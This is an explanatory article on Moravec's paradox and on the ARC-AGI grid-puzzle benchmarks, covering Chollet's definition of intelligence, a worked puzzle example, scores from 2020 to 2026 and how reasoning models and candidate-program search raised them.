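# Tasks easy for humans but hard for frontier AI models

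## Moravec's paradox and its cognitive form

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines can struggle with tasks people find effortless, yet easily do tasks people find hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now also apply the name to cases that involve no robot, in which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, have failed at puzzles, questions about pictures and common-sense problems that ordinary people handle easily.

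### The original observation

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts the surprising discovery that seeing and handling objects was harder to program than reasoning. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, but even the best control programs took hours to find and lift a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, with a person typing in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

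Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People don't find these skills impressive because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived. How hard a task is for a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it requires. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that playing chess far better than any human is not computationally difficult, and that champions seem brilliant only in comparison with other people.

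Moravec estimated that reproducing what the human retina does would take about a billion computations per second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the time, and that reproducing a whole brain would take ten thousand times as much. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

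Marvin Minsky had come to a similar view by counting the pieces of knowledge that programs needed. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he remarked on the odd order in which programs had appeared: logic proofs in 1956, college calculus in 1961, high-school algebra around 1965, and only around 1970 a program that could stack a child's building blocks. The calculus program contained about 100 facts and earned an A on an MIT exam. The blocks program needed about a thousand fragments of knowledge, covering shape, colour, space, time and grammar, and more ways for them to interact. Minsky's explanation, which does not rest on evolution, is that an expert can often get by on deep but narrow knowledge, whereas common sense draws on many kinds at once.

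People do not notice this machinery in themselves. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, points out that a child knows not to pull a block out of the tower to add it to the top, but a programmer has to spell that out. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," Minsky concluded. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Steven Pinker summarized the lesson as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted from this that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades.

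The evolutionary account cannot rest on a skill's age alone. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In Erdil's account, which he calls speculative, an ancient skill is hard to copy only if getting better at it also greatly improved survival and reproduction. This is true of sight and movement but not of communication in most species, because a good communicator gains little among bad ones. Erdil also doubts that hardware explains the gap, since he estimates that the brain's raw processing power is similar to that of a single H100, a widely used AI chip. The brain's advantage would then have to lie in better algorithms for particular tasks.

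Robots' abilities remain uneven. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

### The cognitive form

In the cognitive form of the paradox, models fail at tasks that people do with little effort, even though the tasks require no physical skill. The model only receives a paragraph, a grid or a picture. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

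Moravec partly anticipated this. His 1991 list of areas where computers lagged humans a million-fold included common-sense knowledge and "intuitive and visual problem solving" alongside perception and movement. He gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

Coloured-grid puzzles fit the 1988 statement awkwardly, though, because Moravec counted intelligence tests among the tasks that are easy for machines, and these puzzles look much like intelligence-test items. Solving them also played no part in our ancestors' survival. A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that the puzzles rely on core knowledge, the notions people have from early childhood, such as objects, number, basic geometry and agents with goals, and that these notions are old even if the puzzles are new. That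 may be right, but it is a further hypothesis about why models fail, and the failures alone do not establish it.

Researchers still use the term "Moravec's paradox". *CogToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people perceive, believe and want), uses it to describe a group of tasks on which two human experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models averaged between 30% and 80% correct. On one type, called Percept tasks, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%.

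### The selection objection

In January 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. A proper test would sample tasks, rate each one's difficulty for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The trouble is the sample. With examples mostly from Narayanan's essay, the possibilities look like this:

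| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; grandmaster chess | Predicting stock prices; picking hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, without anyone remarking on it. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, see so little progress that most serious researchers avoid them. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, such as soccer (easy for humans, hard for machines) and chess (the reverse), will find that human and machine difficulty are inversely related.

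Suppose 400 tasks are divided equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. A task's difficulty for people then carries no information about its difficulty for AI. If we discard the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. Discarding those tasks is enough to change the correlation from zero to minus one.

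*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a blog post, attributes the same mistake to the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, such as simple sums, or hard for both, such as geopolitical forecasting, don't make memorable examples. The post concludes that human and machine difficulty are not aligned, which is a weaker claim than that they are opposite.

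Narayanan also argues that believers in the paradox cannot hold that reasoning in general is easy, because open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which they count among the hard things. Early programs reasoned well in closed domains such as chess, where somebody had written down all the rules. Narayanan's other objection concerns computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Nothing in the paradox suggested that this would happen.

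This objection to the popular slogan seems right. The best reply is to fall back on Moravec's weaker conclusion that human effort is a poor guide to computational difficulty. A weak correlation between the two, positive or negative, would be enough to support that conclusion, and the blog post explicitly accepts that much. Evidence from tasks that nobody chose for being surprising would help.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on simple tasks that behavioural economists pay people to do in experiments. The models scored 100% on addition, 97.6% on finding number pairs with a given sum, 94.1% on decoding letters and 90.0% on completing sequences. They did worse at visual search, such as counting zeros, which economists regard as less demanding than addition. Economists chose these tasks for their own purposes, so this reversal of difficulty is not due to AI researchers' choice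 of tasks. But the paper covers only a handful of tasks, and the models also struggled with Sudoku, which many people find hard too.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a fuller table, covering 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim across several applications. It rates difficulty for people by how long a skilled person would need, with under 30 minutes counted as easy and over two hours as hard. It rates difficulty for AI by the average partial score of five agents from the first half of 2026. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Difficulty for people and for AI therefore rose together, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. Yet only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for the agents. One reason was timing. A person can close a moving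 pop-up without thinking, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

That 11.1% is weak evidence. If the table covers all 108 tasks, the published percentages are possible only if the human-easy group has nine tasks, so 11.1% represents a single task. The tasks were also chosen to be long and difficult workflows, so few would be easy for both humans and models, however common such tasks are in general.

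Erdil's essay predates Narayanan's but offers a more ambitious reply, an attempt to give the paradox the predictive power that Narayanan says it lacks. Erdil suggests that people judge a skill's difficulty by how much performance varies, so walking looks easy because nearly everyone does it well, while mathematics looks hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest. Long and intense evolutionary selection narrows this variation. The wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task. Erdil listed software engineering and the abstract parts of research among the early candidates, and placed the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons much later.

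*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies this idea to about 19,000 work tasks, scoring each on variance in human performance, availability of training data, reliance on tacit knowledge, and the brain's algorithmic head start. Management and science were rated most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction least. However, AI models did the scoring, and Schaal checked the results mainly against other exposure indices, including an earlier one that also relied on AI ratings. The index is a set of predictions, not the test against measured performance that Narayanan called for.

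Selection also affects the newer benchmarks directly, because people who build them look for things models cannot do. In *CogToM*, most of the tasks that were clear to experts but hard for models were types that the benchmark's creators had newly added. Such results can establish that a gap exists and how wide it is, but not what share of all human-easy tasks models fail. Results on new types of task are also harder to interpret because models are less likely to have encountered them in training.

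### Tokens, models and benchmarks

A person and a language model receive the same puzzle in different forms. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which in text are common words or pieces of words. The word "unbelievable" might arrive as three pieces instead of twelve letters. Software replaces each token with an identifying number, which the model converts into a list of values it can compute with.

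A coloured grid often arrives as text as well. Each colour becomes a digit, and each row ends with a line break. In a ten-by-ten grid with one token per digit and one per line break, the square to the right of another is the next token, but the square directly below it is eleven tokens further on. A vertical line, which a person sees at a glance, reaches the model as matching digits at regular intervals in a long string.

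Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In a common design, software cuts the image into small patches, say 16 pixels square, and converts each patch into a list of numbers that goes into the same sequence as the words. An image 224 pixels on a side becomes 196 patches. Detail finer than a patch reaches the rest of the model only if the conversion preserves it.

A language model writes its output one token at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. A base model answers directly, so a hard puzzle with a short answer gets little more computation than an easy one. A reasoning model has had further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works through a problem at length before answering, and each intermediate step becomes part of its input, so it can try an idea, check it and drop it if it fails.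 Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the rule can greatly change the score. On *OSWorld 2.0* the best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks outright but scored 54.8% when partial progress counted. The human baseline is the human score a model is compared with, and its meaning depends on who took the test and how the organisers combined their results. *CogToM* measures human ease by agreement between two experts, and *OSWorld 2.0* by the time a skilled user would need, so neither measures the share of ordinary people who would get a question right.

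## The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles

François Chollet introduced the first version of the grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), while he was working at Google. He named it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. AI models began to score well on ARC-AGI-1 at the end of 2024 and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 during 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, maintains both versions and has run a yearly competition since 2024.

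### Buying skill

Researchers had usually measured progress in AI by comparing machines with people at a particular task, such as chess or a video game. Chollet objected that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance. One way is to build in prior knowledge. For example, an engineer could work out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and write the method as a program, which would score well even though the engineer did the thinking. The other way is to add training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores many situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could play any single video game well but would be useless at a different one.

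Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that could have gone into learning many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have found a shortcut that works only for chess. Moravec had attributed the ease of computer chess to how poorly people play it. Chollet added that even superb play is little evidence of intelligence unless we know how the player acquired the skill.

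Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking three things into account. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the information it gets from practising the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the system met in practice. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, the formula is:

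*intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill level required × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, which has a generalization difficulty of 0.5 for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.5 for the first system and 2 for the second, dividing the difficulty by these sums gives 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The first system counts as four times as intelligent on that task, although both would score the same on a test of skill alone.

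These quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method exists for finding that length, and Chollet conceded that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and asking which needs the least experience to reach a given level of skill.

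The range of tasks also matters, because Chollet doubted that any intelligence is fully general. For example, people quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concluded that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks that suit people and assume only the knowledge people start with.

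### From the definition to the puzzles

Nobody can measure priors and experience exactly, so Chollet designed most features of the test to keep them roughly equal for all solvers.

To limit the role of experience, Chollet gave every task its own rule and only a few demonstration pairs, 3.3 on average in the original set. People wrote most of the tasks by hand. If a single program had generated them, a developer could have solved them all by working out how it worked.

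The tasks rely only on core knowledge, so that all test-takers start with the same priors. An object may persist behind something that covers it, or move until it touches another object. Some tasks involve counting or comparing quantities up to about ten, and others involve simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation, or being inside or outside a boundary. The grids contain no words, pictures of real things or learned symbols such as arrows. The tasks involve goals less directly. A grid doesn't show time passing, but Chollet noted that people can often read a pair of grids as the start and end of a purposeful process.

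Each grid has one to 30 rows and one to 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. The solver has to build the answer from scratch, including its height and width, and only an exact match counts. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid, so guessing is hopeless, unlike in a multiple-choice intelligence test.

The test tasks had to be new to the solver's developers as well as to the solver. Otherwise a developer could solve them and write the solutions into the software. Chollet therefore published 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks but kept another 200 private.

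Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, in case the solver made a slip or the puzzle was slightly ambiguous, but the limit is now two. A task with several test grids also used to count only if the solver got all of them right. Under the current ARC-AGI-2 rule, described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the solver earns credit for the fraction of a task's test grids it gets right, and the final score is the average over all tasks.

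### A worked example

In one of the public tasks that Chollet used as illustrations, a red object moves towards a blue object until the two touch. The puzzle below is a smaller, invented example of the same rule. R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square.

```
Demonstration 1

. . . . . .         . . . . . .
R R . . B B   -->   . . R R B B
. R . . B B         . . . R B B
. . . . . .         . . . . . .

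Demonstration 2

. R R .         . . . .
. R . .         . . . .
. . . .   -->   . R R .
. . . .         . R . .
. B B .         . B B .
. B B .         . B B .

Test

. B B .
. B B .
. . . .
. . . .   -->   ?
. . . .
. . R .
. R R .
```

A person looking at the first pair notices at once that it contains two things, and that the red one has moved across to the blue one, which stayed where it was. The second pair has a different size and direction but shows the same event. In the test grid the blue square is at the top, so the red shape should move up, keep its form and stop when it reaches the blue square:

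```
. B B .
. B B .
. . R .
. R R .
. . . .
. . . .
. . . .
```

This takes a person almost no effort, but the demonstrations alone do not determine the rule. The red shape moves exactly two squares in both, so "move red two squares towards blue" fits them as well as "move red towards blue until they touch". The gap in the test grid is three squares, so the two-square rule would leave the red shape one square short, and that answer receives no credit. The test also requires an upward move, which neither demonstration shows, so a solver that had learned only "right" and "down" would fail too. People prefer the touching rule because they expect contact to affect how objects behave. A solver without that expectation has much less reason to choose it. Chollet warned that picking the simplest program that fits the demonstrations would not be enough to solve the test grids.

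A model that receives the grids as text must first find the objects. If 2 stands for red and 8 for blue, it has to work out from strings such as 220088 and 002288 that three 2s spread over two rows are a single object that moved.

### What ARC-AGI-2 added

The Foundation announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, keeping the format but making the rules harder. In many of the new tasks, several rules interact. The red and blue puzzle, for instance, might also include green shapes that block the red one's path. Other tasks require the solver to apply rules in sequence, such as moving a shape and then filling in the area it now encloses, so a mistake in the first step spoils the second. Some tasks also use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the grids. A small key in one corner might show which colour goes with a shape with one hole and which goes with a shape with two.

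*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. AI systems that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two such systems. One used Grok-4 to write and improve candidate rules in plain English, and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 but 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The other, which wrote programs, scored 77.1% and 26.0%.

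ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private. Scores on the public tasks are less reliable because anyone can study those tasks or train a model on them. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the Foundation has to send them to AI companies' servers to test commercial models, so they could leak. The Foundation uses the private tasks only in its offline test. Chollet and colleagues report record scores only on the two hidden sets.

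The offline test also restricts computing power. The entrant's software runs without internet access on four NVIDIA L4 chips, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and has 12 hours for all 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes per task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on those chips, could generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not a second of the same length. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* put the competition budget at $50 for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each. Commercial models face much looser limits, since the leaderboard includes any system that costs less than $10,000 to run.

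### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle the puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks. Progress sped up in 2024. Newsletters on ARC Prize's *Blog* reported a record of 39% in June and one above 40% in July, and the year's winning entry scored 53.5%. On 20 December 2024 the Foundation announced that a preview of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% when it used far more computation.

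Scores fell almost to zero again with ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. Within a year of that release, GPT-5.5 had reached 85%.

Some of the scores in between were expensive. Chollet and colleagues verified that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own at $0.81 per task. With a harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model repeatedly check and revise its solutions, it scored 54% at $31 per task, about 38 times the cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached the same level for half as much. In February 2026, the solver from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) took the lead at almost $39 per task. It generated many candidate answers and had models judge them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC-AGI results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a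 factor of more than a thousand.

| Date | Test | System | Set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first competition | Private | about 20% | not known |
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, writing many candidate programs | Public | 50% | not known |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARChitects, winners of ARC Prize 2024 | Private | 53.5% | not known |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3 preview | Semi-private | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computation | not known |
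| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 98.5% | not known |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3 | Semi-private | about 3% | not known |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, winners of ARC Prize 2025 | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
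| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Land's solver | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| April 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 85% | not known |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | not known |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen's offline system | Private | 91.25% | not known |

The latest commercial scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026. It does not name the test set, but under the Foundation's policy the scores should be from the semi-private set. GPT-6.2 has the best result on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of its predecessor GPT-6 (95.0%) and of GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (both 94.2%).

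ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries in the table, dating from June to November 2026, all score 98.5% on it, while their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%. Perhaps they all fail the same one or two ARC-AGI-1 items, which would be easier to explain if those items were faulty or ambiguous.

Weaker models with the same score on ARC-AGI-1 can still differ on ARC-AGI-2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but 60.4% and 72.9% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. Not every new model scores this well. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, added to the table in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the winning score of 2020, and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

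### The 2026 competition

The Foundation published the results of ARC Prize 2026 on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private set, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. On a set of 120 tasks, 91.25% equals 109.5 tasks, and the half presumably comes from partial credit on tasks with more than one test grid.

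Chen and three other teams passed the competition's 85% target and shared a $150,000 bonus. Chen also received the Grand Prize, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first that anyone has won. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, this was the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2, so the Grand Prize would have gone to the top score even if no one had reached 85%.

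The private result matters more than another few points on the commercial leaderboard would have, because a system that runs offline cannot consult a larger model or send the tasks to anyone, and the tasks had not passed through a company's servers beforehand. The result also shows how quickly small systems caught up. The best offline entry was 30 points behind the best commercial systems at the end of 2025 and less than five points behind a year later. The offline and commercial scores come from different sets of tasks, but Land cites the Foundation's view that they should be comparable as long as a system is not overfitted, meaning tuned too closely to tasks it has already seen.

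In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the gap in efficiency still required "fundamental science and new ideas". Entrants closed both gaps before the end of the year, if efficiency means staying within the competition's computing limits. It is less clear whether they needed new ideas or only good engineering, but all the winning entries are open source, so other researchers can examine them.

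Much smaller systems improved too. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), won the Foundation's 2025 paper prize with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, Faisal reports, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which despite its name normally ranks entries on the semi-private tasks. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so a model doesn't need to be that large to solve a fair share of these puzzles.

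### Whether the scores measure intelligence

A high score on ARC-AGI is not in itself evidence of high intelligence by Chollet's own definition, because developers can train a system to be skilled at these puzzles, as they can for other tasks. Chollet hoped to prevent this by choosing tasks for which new data would be hard to generate. Yet NVARC, the 2025 winner, relied heavily on synthetic data, which is practice material generated by software. A system can gain a lot of experience this way without seeing a hidden task.

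Harnesses raise the same problem through prior knowledge, since their designers know what kind of puzzle to expect. Chollet and colleagues noted that the harnesses they had seen were domain-specific. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when an observer raised this about Poetiq's solver, the company answered that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use. The system may work on other kinds of tasks, but an ARC-AGI score cannot confirm that it does.

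Cost per task also doesn't measure efficiency as Chollet defines it, although the Foundation presents it as a key measure of efficiency. His formula divides by priors and experience, and the price of an answer includes neither. A model that had practised on millions of similar puzzles might solve a new one at very low cost, but it would score lower under the formula because of that practice. Chollet suggested that one could also compare systems by the computation or energy they use, but only as an alternative to his main definition.

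Other critics question the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. Chollet would not entirely disagree, since he offered his definition as a useful one, not the only correct one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that researchers who tie the definition to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence.

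Chollet saw this risk and acknowledged in the 2019 paper that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it with the psychologist Allen Newell's 1973 hopes for chess, which were later disappointed.

Some of the Foundation's own results support the worry that high scores reflect aptitude for one class of puzzle. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed grids with interactive games. This weakness could not be inferred from its score on the grid puzzles. It did not last, as ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 less than two months later.

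## What step-by-step reasoning added

Between 2020 and 2024, larger language models made little progress on the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports ARC-AGI-1 scores of 0% for GPT-3, near zero for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. Changing how a model worked on each puzzle made far more difference. In June 2024, GPT-4o reached 50% on the public tasks using a harness that had it write many candidate programs for each task. The two GPT-4o scores come from different sets of tasks, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap.

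### Base models beside reasoning models

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before answering. The table compares two base models with two of OpenAI's reasoning models at different settings. The scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and a comparison that ARC Prize published in June 2025.

| Model | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
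|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Base | 4.4% | 0.0% | $0.01 |
| Grok 3 | Base | 5.5% | 0.0% | $0.14 |
| o4-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 21% | 1.6% | $0.05 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| o3, low effort | Reasoning | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o3, medium effort | Reasoning | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |

Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, so size alone did not help. Two models from xAI are more closely matched. Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort, three times Grok 3's score, and each model cost about one cent per task.

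More reasoning effort also raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Going from low to medium doubled o4-mini's score and brought it level with o3 at low effort. On ARC-AGI-2, more effort made almost no difference. The score for o3 rose from 1.9% to 2.9%, about one more task out of 120, at twice the cost. In the June comparison, o3-pro scored 4.9% and o3 at high effort scored 6.5%, though o3-pro cost nine times as much per task. The best reasoning models of 2026 score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Since extra time helped so little in 2025, the later models presumably use it more effectively.

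Raising the effort setting helps less near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort, while its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at maximum. Results on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks show how much of such a difference could be luck, since the model solved eight tasks only at maximum effort and three only at high effort. Under one harness on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with no reasoning than at low effort.

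When ARC Prize ran o3 at high effort, the answers that came back first were more often right, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens, likely because the model takes longer on hard puzzles and still fails. On puzzles that o3 could solve at medium effort, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer. Chollet and colleagues report an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

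### The o3 preview of December 2024

OpenAI asked for two tests of its o3 preview. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The first test used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles and the second used 5.7 billion, or roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The extra computation therefore went into about 170 times as many attempts of similar length, and raised the score by about 12 percentage points. ARC Prize guessed that a second model guided the search by evaluating lines of reasoning, but called its account of how o3 worked speculation.

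The cost is uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated $200 per task for the cheaper test and $20,000 for the other. ARC Prize later applied o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens to the same runs and got about $26 and $4,560. Its human testers cost about $5 per task.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the same hidden set at medium effort, 23 points below the cheaper preview run. ARC Prize passed on OpenAI's explanation, which lists several changes:

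- The released o3 was a different model. It accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.
- OpenAI did not offer customers as much computation per question as the preview had used.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It did not train the released model on them directly, though copies on the internet had probably reached it.

Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not tested a version of the preview without the ARC training, so the effect of that training is unknown. Missing answers explain only part of the gap. The released model failed to return seven of the 100 answers, and it would have scored only 60% even if all seven had been right. High effort might have narrowed the gap further, but o3 returned only 37 answers at that setting. It got 82% of those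 right, which overstates how well it would have done on the full set because it tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models gain much of their skill during training. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely.

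Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average, so training strengthens the steps that led to it. Each wrong attempt is 0.25 below, so training weakens its steps a little. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the average and this signal disappears. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

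Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad idea become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often, so the developer does not have to show the model how to reason. Chollet and colleagues found such habits in the reasoning of commercial models on grid puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote that it needed to "re-examine the box configuration" after finding that its answer might break one of the puzzle's constraints.

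Grid puzzles suit this kind of training well because a program can compare the model's grid with the correct one square by square. But the program checks only the final grid, so a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons soundly.

### Many candidates and a check

A second way to use more computation is to have a model write many short programs for one puzzle. The harness runs each program on the demonstration inputs, keeps those that reproduce every demonstration output, and runs one of them on the test grid.

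Suppose one candidate in twenty is right. Each candidate is then wrong with probability 0.95, and 100 independent candidates are all wrong with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one is right is

*1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%*

With six candidates the chance would be only 26%, and with 14 about 51%. So a model that is usually wrong can solve nearly every puzzle if there is a way to pick out its rare correct answers.

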